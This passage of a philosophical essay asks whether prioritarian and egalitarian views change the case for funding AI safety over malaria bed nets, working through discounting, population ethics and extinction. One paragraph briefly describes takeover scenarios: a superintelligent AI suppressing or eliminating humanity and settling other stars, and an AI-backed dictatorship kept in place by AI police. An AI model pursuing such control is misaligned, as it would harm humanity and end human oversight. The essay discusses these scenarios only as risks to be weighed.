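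That difference affects the choice between nets and AI work far more than the bonus for concentrated risk does. If small children in poor countries are 1% of the people extinction would kill, the break-even cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point at γ = 2 rises from about $9 billion to about $70 billion. So ex ante prioritarians may be more willing than ex post prioritarians to fund AI work, even though they care about who bears a risk.

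### Objections to each way of weighing risk

The ex ante approach can recommend an option that is sure to turn out worse by its own standards. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, give a case with two people and two equally likely results. One policy leaves them at well-being levels of 20 and 80, or 60 and 40. The other leaves them at 10 and 90, or 80 and 20. The total is always 100, and the first policy produces less inequality whichever result occurs. But the expected levels are 40 and 60 under the first policy and 45 and 55 under the second, which are more equal, so an ex ante prioritarian must choose the second.

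Ex ante prioritarians can also change their minds partway through. After tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a prize, they seem to have a reason to toss it again before handing the prize over, since a new toss would make the two people's prospects equal again. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that a decision can take account of the past, and a person who has already had a fair chance isn't owed another. That seems right about coin tosses, but it doesn't help with the two policies above.

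The main objection to ex post prioritarianism is that it can override what everyone would prefer beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve with a patient, Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must be treated before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 or 7, and treatment for the slight one with 2 or 10. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second, but an ex post prioritarian who values each outcome by the square root of her well-being would choose the first. Nobody else is affected, so it's hard to see whose claim could justify this choice.

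The same thing happens when everyone faces one shared risk. Suppose everyone will have a well-being level of 64 unless a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening, leaves everyone at 16. Each person would give up at most 0.48 units to remove the risk if they went by expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 2 would have everyone give up as much as 1.9 units, almost four times that amount, even though everyone is equally well off in both outcomes. This is a problem for a government deciding how much to tax everyone for AI safety, but it matters less for a donor choosing between two ways of saving lives.

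Some prioritarians answer that priority is only for settling conflicts between people, so it has no role in Anandi's case. Others accept the verdict because helping her matters more if she turns out badly off. A more general defence starts from a case where Carlie and Dave can either have 50 each or take a gamble that leaves one at 80 and the other at 20, with equal chances. Anyone who accepts the transfer principle thinks the equal result is better than either unequal one, even if it gives each person very slightly less than 50. Yet both Carlie and Dave would then have a higher expected well-being from the gamble. So anyone who wants to favour the worse-off must sometimes reject either what everyone prefers beforehand or what is sure to turn out better. Fleurbaey thinks the preferences should be overridden here because they rest on ignorance, since either Carlie or Dave would refuse the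 gamble if they knew how it would end.

All these cases assume that a prospect is as good for a person as its expected well-being. The conflict shrinks if a prospect's value for a person should instead be judged cautiously, with a possible loss counting for more than an equal gain. It disappears if the right degree of caution matches g exactly, because each person would then rank prospects as the ex post prioritarian does. Such a match would be a remarkable coincidence unless the same reasons determined both g and the right degree of caution.

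Fleurbaey's rule follows people's preferences when they all share one fate and penalizes inequality when they don't, which avoids the worst problems on each side. But it violates separability. If Ann wants to take a risk that concerns only her, the rule may allow or forbid it depending on how well off Bob is, even though his welfare is fixed. The welfare of the dead is also fixed, so it too can affect what the rule allows, as in Parfit's complaint about the ancient Egyptians. If a donor leaves the dead out, the ranking of bed nets and AI work can change simply because some people have died since the donor made it.

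## Whether benefits to better-off future people count for less

So far the comparison has counted only people alive now, but most of the people longtermists hope to help will live later. They will probably be richer than we are. If we give priority to the worse-off, a gain to future people matters less than an equal gain to someone in extreme poverty today. So if AI work does most of its good by improving future lives, it seems to lose much of its value, and perhaps its lead over bed nets.

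This argument is easiest to test on people who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose AI work can change how well future people live, but not who they are or how many there are. This assumption is artificial, since almost any large policy affects who has children with whom, and when. But it lets us ask how much it matters to improve a life without also asking how much is lost when a life never begins.

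### Date of birth and level of well-being

Many economists give a benefit less weight the later it comes, even if the person who receives it is no better off than we are. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, rejects this practice when the population is fixed. He imagines two outcomes. In the first, a person born early has a lifetime well-being of 50 and a person born late has 100, and in the second these levels are swapped. A discount for birth date makes the second outcome better, though both contain one life at 50 and one at 100. The discount can even favour one outcome when everyone fares equally well in both. If Jim's parents froze him as an embryo so that he had an equally good life starting 60 years later, the discount would rank that outcome lower. Adler thinks a higher level of well-being can weaken a person's claim, but he sees no reason why a later birth should.

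Zuber and Fleurbaey's *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics* likewise separates equal treatment of generations from priority to the worse-off. Cowen's *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007) points out that we can adjust for people's wealth directly without also discounting for time. A time discount of 1% a year divides the value of a benefit 500 years from now by about 145, even if it would go to someone in misery. By contrast, a discount for well-being would leave that benefit at full value if the person were as badly off as today's poorest, and would increase its value if the person were worse off still.

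In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that discounting future benefits even modestly just because they come later would defeat their argument. They think the argument survives giving priority to the worse-off, but whether it does depends on how heavily that priority discounts benefits to better-off future people.

### How large the discount is

Under the Atkinson formula, if future people have ten times the lifetime well-being of the people nets help, small gains to the future people count 1/10 as much at γ = 1 and 1/100 as much at γ = 2.

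Greaves and MacAskill's estimates leave room for discounts of that size. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On those assumptions, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. They multiply this by a main, a low and a restricted estimate of the expected number of future people. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, at $4,000 a life.

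The table shows how these figures change if everyone who benefits from AI work has ten times the well-being of the people nets help. Each life saved counts as the same amount of well-being.

| Expected future people | Lives per $100 of AI safety | Multiple of nets, unweighted | Multiple at γ = 1 | Multiple at γ = 2 | γ at which nets draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 4 trillion | 400 billion | 13.6 |
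| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 40 million | 4 million | 400,000 | 7.6 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 3.6 |

In an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill replied in this way to the argument from richer future people. They thought that AI work and similar projects were so far ahead that only quite extreme priority would reverse the ranking. The table supports them, but it understates the weight that ex post prioritarians give to a small child's death. The two-year-old in the earlier example had a lifetime total of 1 and would have reached 25. Each unit this child gains by surviving counts about 34 times as much at γ = 1, and 2,500 times as much at γ = 2, as a unit gained by someone at 250. On the restricted estimate, this reduces AI work's lead to about 120 times at γ = 1 and 1.6 times at γ = 2. So a degree of priority that many prioritarians would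 consider reasonable could almost eliminate the lead.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures are also from June 2021, when Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was the only major foundation focused on AI risk and spent less than $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument, so a donor can't assume that $100 buys as much now. Their figures also combine catastrophes that kill everyone with ones that leave a large population living badly. The discount in the table applies only to improving lives that exist either way, so lives that never begin need separate treatment.

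The restricted estimate may be too generous. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a world where each century of human life has the same value and the risk of extinction never changes. If that risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century. With 10 billion lives per century, Greaves and MacAskill's method would then give 0.04 lives per $100 spent on AI safety, 1.6 times the figure for nets. If future people were ten times as well off, any γ above about 0.2 would put nets ahead. Longtermists can answer that the risk will fall steeply once humanity gets through the present dangers. Thorstad considers this poorly supported, but without an assumption like this, giving the worse-off very mild priority could change the ranking.

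### What priority adds to the Ramsey rule

Economists usually express a discount for richer future people as an annual rate. Suppose a safe project takes a dollar of consumption from people now and returns more than a dollar to people later. The social discount rate is the lowest annual return that makes the project worthwhile. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

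r = ρ + ηG

Here ρ is the discount for time alone, which Ramsey rejected, and G is the growth rate of consumption per person. The income elasticity η sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With ρ = 0, η = 1 and 2% growth, the discount rate is 2%. This discount is utilitarian because it reflects only that an extra dollar benefits a richer person less.

Prioritarians also give less weight to the well-being that the dollar produces. Adler and Treich derive the rate that results. With ρ = 0 and η = 1, which makes well-being rise with the logarithm of consumption, it is approximately:

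r = G × (1 + γ/ln(c/c₀))

Here c is present consumption and c₀ is the consumption level at which well-being is zero. If people now consume 20 times c₀, priority raises the rate from 2% to about 2.7% at γ = 1 and 3.3% at γ = 2. If they consume only twice c₀, it raises the rate to 4.9% and 7.8%. The rate grows without limit as c approaches c₀, so the choice of zero point matters here too.

Over long periods, priority adds less than these annual rates suggest. After a century of 2% growth, people who began at 20 times c₀ would consume 7.2 times as much but have only 1.66 times the well-being. A utilitarian would divide the value of an extra dollar by 7.2, while a prioritarian would divide it by 12 at γ = 1 and by 20 at γ = 2. When benefits are already measured in well-being, as in the table above, only the extra division by 1.66 (γ = 1) or 2.8 (γ = 2) applies. Adler likewise points out that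 the function that converts consumption into well-being already reflects the lower value of a rich person's dollar, so a further discount for it would count it twice.

A tenfold difference in well-being is more plausible than this suggests, because the people whom nets help are much worse off than the average person. Suppose well-being is zero at $500 a year. Someone with $25,000 a year then has about five times the annual well-being of someone at the extreme poverty line, and about ten times the lifetime well-being if they also live twice as long. Adler and Treich's formula leaves out this gap because it assumes that everyone alive at one time is equally well off.

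Giving priority to the worse-off also limits how much the present must sacrifice for a richer future. Adler considers two generations of equal size whose well-being is proportional to their consumption. The first has 100 units to consume or invest, and whatever it invests quadruples before the second consumes it. A utilitarian would have the first generation invest everything and consume nothing. Adler's formula gives the results for other values of γ, the parameter that sets how much priority the worse-off receive.

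| Priority parameter | First generation consumes | Second generation consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 320 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 67 | 133 |
| Without limit | 80 | 80 |

Some economists defend discounting for time because they think the present would otherwise have to impoverish itself. Adler replies that giving priority to the worse-off already prevents this without treating later people as less important, and that such cases can help us decide how large γ should be. John Rawls addressed the same worry with a principle of just savings. This model would give a prioritarian good reason to limit what today's poor forgo for AI work if that work only made a rich future richer, but much of it aims to prevent a future worse than the present.

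### Futures in which AI goes badly

Greaves and MacAskill briefly defend the robustness of their case. They first consider someone who is averse to risk in total well-being, so that a loss matters more when the total is already low. Such a person has more reason to prevent catastrophes, as AI safety work aims to do. Greaves and MacAskill then say that similar remarks apply, with minor modifications, to ex post prioritarianism.

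The two views can lead to different conclusions, though, because prioritarians apply the function g to each person's well-being rather than to the total. A total can be low because few people exist, even if all of them live well. Giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for preventing a catastrophe only if the catastrophe leaves individuals badly off.

The next table compares several changes in a future person's lifetime well-being with saving the poor adult from the earlier example, which would raise that adult's lifetime well-being from 15 to 25. Each entry is the value of the change divided by the value of saving that adult.

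| Change for a future person | Unweighted | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 250 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| From 5 to 250 | 24.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| From 5 to 25 | 2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| From 1 to 250 | 24.9 | 10.8 | 37 |

Making a good life better loses about 90% of its relative value at γ = 1 and 99% at γ = 2. Lifting someone from 5 to 250 loses about 70%, because most of the gain comes after the person is already well off. Lifting someone from 5 to 25 becomes more valuable relative to the rescue, and so does lifting someone from 1 to 250 at γ = 2. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is therefore strongest when a bad AI future would contain many people in a terrible condition. It is much weaker when AI work would only turn a good future into a better one, although AI work could still come out ahead if it started out many thousands of times more valuable.

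They describe two ways in which a bad future could have a very large population. In one, a superintelligent AI takes control, permanently suppresses or eliminates humanity, and then settles other star systems to pursue its own goals. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses superintelligence to dominate the world and passes control to an AI with the same ideology, which rules indefinitely. AI police could prevent any rebellion. In either case, the regime might want a large workforce or following, so many people could live badly for a very long time.

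The dictator case fits the assumption of a fixed population better. A regime that kept billions of people in fear and poverty would make them worse off than they would have been under a better government. After an AI takeover, the population might consist almost entirely of AIs that would never have existed if humans had stayed in control. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such AIs could have moral status, so their well-being would matter. But prioritarians give extra weight to these AIs only if they have well-being and it is low. A prioritarian would therefore have no such reason to prevent a takeover that led to a galaxy of contented AIs or of machines that feel nothing.

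The worst futures might contain lives with so much suffering that their well-being is below zero, and the Atkinson formula cannot rank futures that include them. Adler and Treich suggest setting the zero point at or below the worst life in any outcome under consideration, though they regard this choice as open to debate. Under this formula, lowering the zero point to allow for terrible futures also reduces the discount on benefits to people in rich ones. If the zero point moves down 100 units to the worst possible life, well-being levels of 25 and 250 become 125 and 350. The better-off person then has 2.8 times the well-being of the other, so at γ = 1 a small gain to that person gets 1/2.8 of the weight of the same gain to the other, instead of 1/10.

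It also matters that Greaves and MacAskill's claim is about ex post prioritarianism. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of going badly, and a future person will end up at 5 if it does and at 250 if it doesn't. Their expected well-being is almost 248, so ex ante prioritarians treat them as having excellent prospects. Slightly lowering the chance of the bad result is worth about a quarter as much on the ex ante view as on the ex post view at γ = 1, and about one forty-ninth as much at γ = 2. Ex ante prioritarians would therefore discount this kind of AI work heavily even though it prevents misery.

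### Whether the worst-off will be richer

The argument that benefits to future people count for less because they will be richer usually relies on a long record of rising living standards. But a rising average doesn't guarantee that the people at the bottom will gain. For example, the share of people in extreme poverty has barely changed since 2019, according to the World Bank. In their early draft, Greaves and MacAskill warned that future people could be worse off than today's extreme poor because of climate change, misaligned superintelligence or a repressive global regime.

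Even a small chance of such a future can outweigh a high average. Suppose a future person has a 90% chance of reaching 250 and a 10% chance of ending at 5, for an expected level of about 226. If we could give this person a small benefit that arrives in either case, an ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 would value it as highly as the same benefit to someone certain to be at 42. With γ = 2, it would count as much as the same benefit to someone certain to be at 16, who is worse off than the poor adult who survives to reach 25. The same holds if we know that a tenth of future people will be at 5 and the rest at 250, but can't tell who will be where.

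Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) similarly argue in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* that a negative discount rate, which gives later benefits more weight than present ones, may be right for climate policy. Their reason is that future growth is uncertain and climate policies do more good in the bad scenarios. They also cite harm to the poorest populations as a reason for a low rate. The same reasoning favours AI work that would help people most if things went badly, such as work to keep any one group from using AI to seize permanent control. It gives little support to work whose benefits would arrive only if everyone were already rich.

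A donor deciding whether to fund AI safety can't assume that the future will be rich, because AI may determine whether it is. If AI goes well, even the worst-off might live better than most people do today, and further gains to them would count for much less. But the value of preventing a bad outcome depends on how well off people would be in both the bad outcome and the good one. An ex post prioritarian who set the weight using only the good outcome would ignore the misery that the work is meant to prevent.

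## Whether priority makes preventing extinction count more or less

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later people from being born. The prioritarian formula puts no value on that loss, because it compares outcomes in which the same N people exist.

Prioritarians need a further rule for what a new life is worth before they can apply the formula to populations of different sizes. Adding a constant to g changes no rankings in a fixed population, because it raises every outcome's total by the same amount. But when the population varies, the constant is added once per person, so it can determine whether a new life counts as good or bad. At γ = 2, for instance, the Atkinson formula gives a life at level w the value −1/w. This works for comparing two treatments of one patient, but when these values are summed over a growing population, every extra life counts as a loss, however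 happy, and extinction counts as an improvement.

### The value of a new life

Total prioritarians set g(0) = 0, where zero is the level of a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and add up g(w) for everyone who ever lives. Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, shows that on this rule it is better to create a life at level l than to give l units of well-being to someone already above zero. The first units in any life have the most weight, and an existing person with a positive level already has them. If g is the square root, creating a life at 10 adds 3.2 to the total, while raising someone from 10 to 20 adds 1.3. Possible people's units count for more only because they start from zero, not because the people are merely possible.

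The next table compares creating a life at 100 with several benefits to people who already exist. Each entry is the value of the new life divided by the value of the benefit.

| Benefit to an existing person | Utilitarian | Square root (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 25 (saving the two-year-old) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| From 10 to 20 | 10 | 7.6 |
| From 15 to 25 (saving the poor adult) | 10 | 8.9 |
| From 100 to 110 | 10 | 20.5 |

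Priority therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction relative to helping the worst-off, and raises it relative to helping people already well off. For a gain of ten units, the dividing line is at about level 20.

The reduction is small even for the two-year-old, because a saved infant and a new person both receive the heavily weighted first units. No choice of g makes a new life at 100 count for less than saving a newborn who would reach 25, since the new person gets everything the newborn would get and more. By contrast, priority can remove most of the value of improving lives that will exist anyway. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future population, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as nets. If the lives at stake are new lives at least as good as those that nets save, total prioritarians have no reason to reduce that ratio.

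But they can't use the Atkinson formula with γ of 1 or more, because any new life above zero would be infinitely more valuable than any gain to someone already above it. They need a milder function or one less steep near zero.

### Larger populations with less well-being

Utilitarians who add up well-being already face what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If each person's well-being is 100 in the first population and 1 in the second, a utilitarian prefers the second once it has more than a trillion people. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being prefers it once it has more than 100 billion, because each life at 1 counts a tenth as much as a life at 100 instead of a hundredth. The larger population can then be better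 with little more than a tenth of the total well-being, which Holtug calls the super-repugnant conclusion.

The same weights affect how extinction compares with a future in which people survive but live poorly. If AI left ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 instead of 100, a utilitarian would say their lives had lost 99% of their value, and this prioritarian would say 90%. Total prioritarians therefore care more than utilitarians about whether future people exist, and less about whether their lives are excellent.

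*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis 2022) raises a related problem with smaller numbers. It is plausible that ten people at well-being 49 are better than five at 100 and five at 0, but much less plausible that they are better than five people at 100 and nobody else, since the five have more well-being in total and each is better off. Yet total prioritarians must say so, because the square roots of well-being sum to 70 for the ten people and 50 for the five.

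Parfit thought that priority applies only when the same people exist in both outcomes, and that other principles must deal with the remaining cases. A donor who agrees could use priority to compare nets with the deaths of people now alive, but would need a separate theory for the lives that extinction prevents. Francis argues that this doesn't escape the problem:

1. Two people at just under 50 are better than one person at 100 and another barely above zero. Any prioritarian accepts this.
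2. One person at 100 and nobody else is at least as good as two people at just under 50.
3. So one person at 100 and nobody else is better than that person and another barely above zero.

An egalitarian can accept the third claim, because the extra person creates inequality. Prioritarians say comparisons between people don't matter in themselves, so they have no obvious reason to regret adding a life that is worth living. If they reject the third claim, they have to give up the second, which rules out spreading less well-being over more people.

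Francis applies this to populations about the size of ours. The example starts with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 and adds twenty billion at 1. If the addition makes things no worse, and raising two people from 1 to 20 matters more than lowering one person from 100 to 20, then a population of thirty billion at 20 is no worse than one of ten billion at 100. Francis finds this conclusion hard to believe, but concedes that every consistent theory of population may have some unattractive implication.

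Another natural compromise is to give priority among people who exist in both outcomes and count everyone else's well-being without weights. Holtug shows that this makes rankings inconsistent. In an invented example, Pat is at 100 and Quinn at 16 in outcome A, and both are at 49 in outcome B. In outcome C, Pat and Rosa are at 49, and Quinn never exists. People who exist in both outcomes count at 20 times the square root of their well-being, so that a small gain at level 100 counts the same with or without priority. A and B are equally good, at 280 each. B and C are also equally good, since Rosa replaces Quinn at the same level. But when A is compared with C, only Pat gets priority, and A scores higher, at 216 against 189, even though both are as good as B. A donor who gives priority to the living and adds up the well-being of the unborn can't avoid this kind of inconsistency.

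### Miserable lives

Some future lives may be worse than never existing. Because units of well-being matter more at lower levels, total prioritarians think the badness of creating a person at −l outweighs the goodness of creating one at l. Holtug calls this the weak asymmetry. The square root can't illustrate it, because its slope at zero is infinite, which means no prioritarian function can extend it to negative levels. We can instead use g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), which gives a life at 100 a value of 0.63 and a life at −100 a value of −1.72.

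If every future life were at one of those two levels, a utilitarian would think the future worth having as long as fewer than half were miserable. With this g, the limit falls to 27%. For this reason, Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, says prioritarianism supports "a more pessimistic attitude toward the value of the future" than total utilitarianism does. Mogensen counts every being whose interests matter morally, including animals and any digital minds that qualify, so happy human lives alone wouldn't settle the matter. This pessimism lowers the value of preventing extinction more if misery is common, and makes little difference if nearly all future lives are good.

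Holtug thinks the weak asymmetry counts in favour of prioritarianism. Many people hold a stronger view, that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people isn't good. On that view, nothing could make up for even one miserable child, so other things being equal it would be better if everyone stopped having children. The weak asymmetry gives extra weight to misery without implying this. In 1999 Holtug argued that total utilitarianism was a more plausible view about population than prioritarianism, but later called this a mistake, partly because of the weak asymmetry.

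Holtug also points to a negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Utilitarians think ten billion people at −100 is a better outcome than slightly more than a trillion people at −1. With the function above, prioritarians agree only once the larger group reaches about 1.7 trillion people. Holtug argues that someone drawn to prioritarianism will probably care more about this case because it concerns people who are much worse off.

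### Critical levels

Prioritarians can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that adding a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some critical level above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula, in which each person contributes g(w) − g(l), where l is now the critical level. If g is the square root and the critical level is 20, a life at 10 contributes √10 − √20, or about −1.3. Adding that life therefore makes the world worse, even though the person may be glad to be alive.

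A future containing only such lives would then be worse than no future, setting aside the harm extinction does to people alive now. In a mixed future, about four lives at 10 would cancel out one life at 100, compared with eight for a utilitarian with the same critical level.

With a critical level of 20, stronger priority can be used again, because g(20) is finite even when g(0) is not. The table shows the value of creating a life at 100 divided by the value of each benefit, at that critical level.

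| Benefit to an existing person | Utilitarian | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 25 (saving the two-year-old) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| From 10 to 20 | 8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| From 100 to 110 | 8 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 44 |

At γ = 2, saving the two-year-old matters as much as creating 24 lives at 100. The units below 20 have the most weight, and they no longer count for new people but still count for the child.

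With a lead of 4,000, AI safety would still be about 170 times as good as nets. But nets can come out ahead if the future is smaller. In Thorstad's model, where the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, AI safety saves only 1.6 times as many lives per dollar as nets. If future lives are at a welfare level of 100, a total prioritarian with γ = 0.5 would consider AI safety four times as good as nets. With a critical level of 20 and γ = 1, it would be 0.8 times as good.

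Critical levels create problems. Francis notes that, with a critical level, many lives that are worth living but fall below it can be worse than a smaller number of lives that are worse than nothing. Critical levels also don't prevent welfare diffusion. Most prioritarians would prefer two people at welfare level 500 to one at 1,001 and another at 100. If they also think that one person alone at 1,001 is better than two at 500, they must conclude that adding someone at 100 makes things worse, even though a life at 100 is very good in Francis's example. If the critical level is raised above 100, the same problem arises at higher welfare levels.

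### Average and person-affecting views

Average prioritarians divide the sum of g(w) by the number of people who ever live. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and puts much less weight on the size of the future. Suppose 100 people have lived at 25, and humanity's survival would add 100 people at 100. If g is the square root, survival raises the average value from 5 to 7.5. If survival would add 10,000 people at 100 instead, the average rises to 9.95, so making the future population 100 times larger only about doubles the gain from survival.

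If future lives would be worse than the average so far, these prioritarians would have a reason to prefer that no one else be born. The average may have to include animals and beings on other planets as well as past people. Mogensen points out that if this wider average is negative, human survival could improve it even if the new lives were not worth living. Tarsney and Thomas have shown that average views nearly agree with total views when the population unaffected by a choice is large enough.

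Other prioritarians could count only people who exist now, or only people who will exist whatever we choose. They would then treat extinction as the deaths of people alive today, and the earlier comparison with the deaths that nets prevent would apply unchanged. But if they counted only people who will exist whatever we choose, creating billions of miserable people would not be bad, since none of them would have existed otherwise.

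People often call these limits "person-affecting", but Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, uses the term for a view with very different implications. He ranks outcomes by what individuals gain and lose, so one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Whether this view covers extinction depends on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing.

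Many philosophers deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing, because someone who never exists can't be worse off. Adler accepts that his approach fails if they are right, since a world of wonderful lives would then be no better than a world where different people had terrible ones. But he is persuaded by a reply from Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Holtug. They argue that if a person exists, we can say that existing is better for that person than never existing, without saying anything about how the person would have fared had they never existed.

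On this view, possible people can gain from existing, and giving more weight to gains at lower levels supports total prioritarianism. The view rules out the average and critical-level versions because both sometimes count adding a happy life as a loss, even though it is worse for nobody. Adler acknowledges that his view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if well-being can be measured on a single scale. So a donor who wants every moral gain to be a gain for someone may still have to count possible people, and therefore accept most of the longtermist case for preventing extinction.

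### Whether smaller catastrophes have lasting effects

Even a donor who counts every future life needs a reason to treat extinction differently from other catastrophes. Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and thought the second was far worse because it would end human history. This conclusion depends on the surviving 1% eventually being able to rebuild the population.

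Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023; book chapter 2025), using economists' models of how many children people have. They grant that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, as it does on total prioritarianism when the quality of those lives stays the same. For each disaster, they divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction. They assume that governments already spend so that an extra dollar would do equal good for people now alive, whichever risk it went to. On that assumption, a longtermist should first reduce the risk with the highest ratio.

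If a disaster kills half the population but leaves farms and factories standing, each survivor has more land and machinery to work with, and wages rise. What happens next depends on the model:

- If social norms determine family size, higher wages change nothing and the population stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.
- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Richer survivors have more children until the population returns to its limit, so the ratio is below 1.
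- In the Barro-Becker model, higher wages help people afford children but also make time away from work more costly. With standard settings, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people. Larger ones lead to a permanent loss even bigger, in percentage terms, than the initial one, and the ratio peaks for disasters that kill about 35%.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the exact percentages. Their more robust result is that the loss is permanent when a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, such as a nuclear war that kills half the population and wrecks half the world's factories and cities. Wages and wealth per person stay the same, so people have no economic reason to change how many children they have. Alexandrie adds that if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion, there is no recovery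 in any of the three models.

This reasoning applies to bed nets too. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 to save a life with nets and $40,000 to give the survivor an average share of the world's capital. The population would then be permanently larger, so $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion future lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. That is far more than the 300,000 Greaves and MacAskill calculate for asteroid detection, but about a quarter of their trillion for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking their figure literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

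If social norms alone determined fertility, the $40,000 of capital would be unnecessary. At $5,000 a life, spending $100 on nets would then permanently raise the population by 2.5 parts in a trillion, while spending $100 on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Nets would be two and a half times as good, the same ratio as in a plain count of present deaths, because the number of future people cancels out of the comparison.

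That calculation probably overstates the value of nets. If parents aim for a certain number of children, some who lose a child will have another, so saving the first child adds fewer people in the long run. Nets do even worse under the Malthusian model, in which saving a life now has no lasting effect on the population. Most economists think that model describes modern societies poorly, since people have become richer and had fewer children. But Alexandrie and Eden suggest that AI could make it relevant again, if machine labour and capital grow until energy or land limits them. Extinction would then be much worse than a disaster from which the population recovers, and AI safety would regain the advantage over nets that a large future gives it.

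## Equality and extinction

Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Extinction would prevent new inequality, because no new people would be born, so they may have to admit that it would be good in one respect. They could still think extinction is bad overall, but their view could lower the value they place on AI safety work. Some people would see the admission as a reason to give up telic egalitarianism.

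### The levelling down objection

The levelling down objection raises a similar worry about cases where nobody dies. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the printed text of the 1991 lecture, Parfit imagines blinding everyone who can see, without using their eyes to help anyone who can't. A telic egalitarian must say this would be better in one way, though it would help nobody. The same is true of a natural disaster that leaves the better-off with no more than everyone else. Nobody acts wrongly in that case, so the objection doesn't depend on blinding people being wrong.

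Most egalitarians are pluralists who also care about total well-being, so they can say that levelling down makes things worse overall. But the objection is that levelling down would not be good in any respect. Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the objection gets much of its force from the premise that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect if there is no one for whom it is better or worse in any respect. He calls this premise the Slogan and thinks we should reject it. One reason is Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. Suppose we use up the world's resources, and as a result different people are born later, with lives worth living but much poorer.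 Those people are not worse off, since otherwise they would never have existed, yet the outcome seems worse. Another reason is the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. If a murderer whose victims are all dead lives happily into old age, a misfortune that ended this happiness might benefit nobody, but many people would see some good in it.

Rejecting the Slogan removes the easiest explanation of why there couldn't be anything good about blinding everyone, but doesn't make it plausible that there is. Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. He also endorses Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarianism conflicts with the Slogan too, so egalitarians wouldn't avoid the conflict by switching to it.

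The Slogan would also apply to extinction. Nobody benefits from the absence of future people whose lives would have been good, so by the Slogan their absence couldn't be better in any respect. An egalitarian who follows Temkin can't use this argument.

### Whether more births mean more inequality

Mogensen examines an argument that applies the egalitarian view to future births:

1. Inequality is in itself bad.
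2. If people continue to be born, there will be many more inequalities.
3. So it would be best, as far as equality is concerned, if nobody else came to exist.

Some egalitarians reject the first premise. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that inequality is a great evil because it stigmatizes people, lets some dominate others and makes the badly-off servile. People born in 2300 can't dominate Stone Age hunters, so on this view the gap between them need not matter. New births into a society of equals would add nothing bad, though births into a rigid hierarchy might.

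For those who accept the first premise, a lot depends on whose inequality counts. Parfit thought a telic egalitarian would naturally include everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. On that view, even a perfectly equal future generation adds inequality if it is better off than its ancestors.

The second premise also depends on how we measure inequality. One way is to add up the differences in well-being between every two people:

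I = ½ × the sum, over all i and j, of |wᵢ − wⱼ|

The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. New people can never lower this total, since they leave the old differences in place and may add new ones. The Gini coefficient divides the same total by the square of the population size n and by average well-being w̄:

G = (1/(2n²w̄)) × the sum, over all i and j, of |wᵢ − wⱼ|

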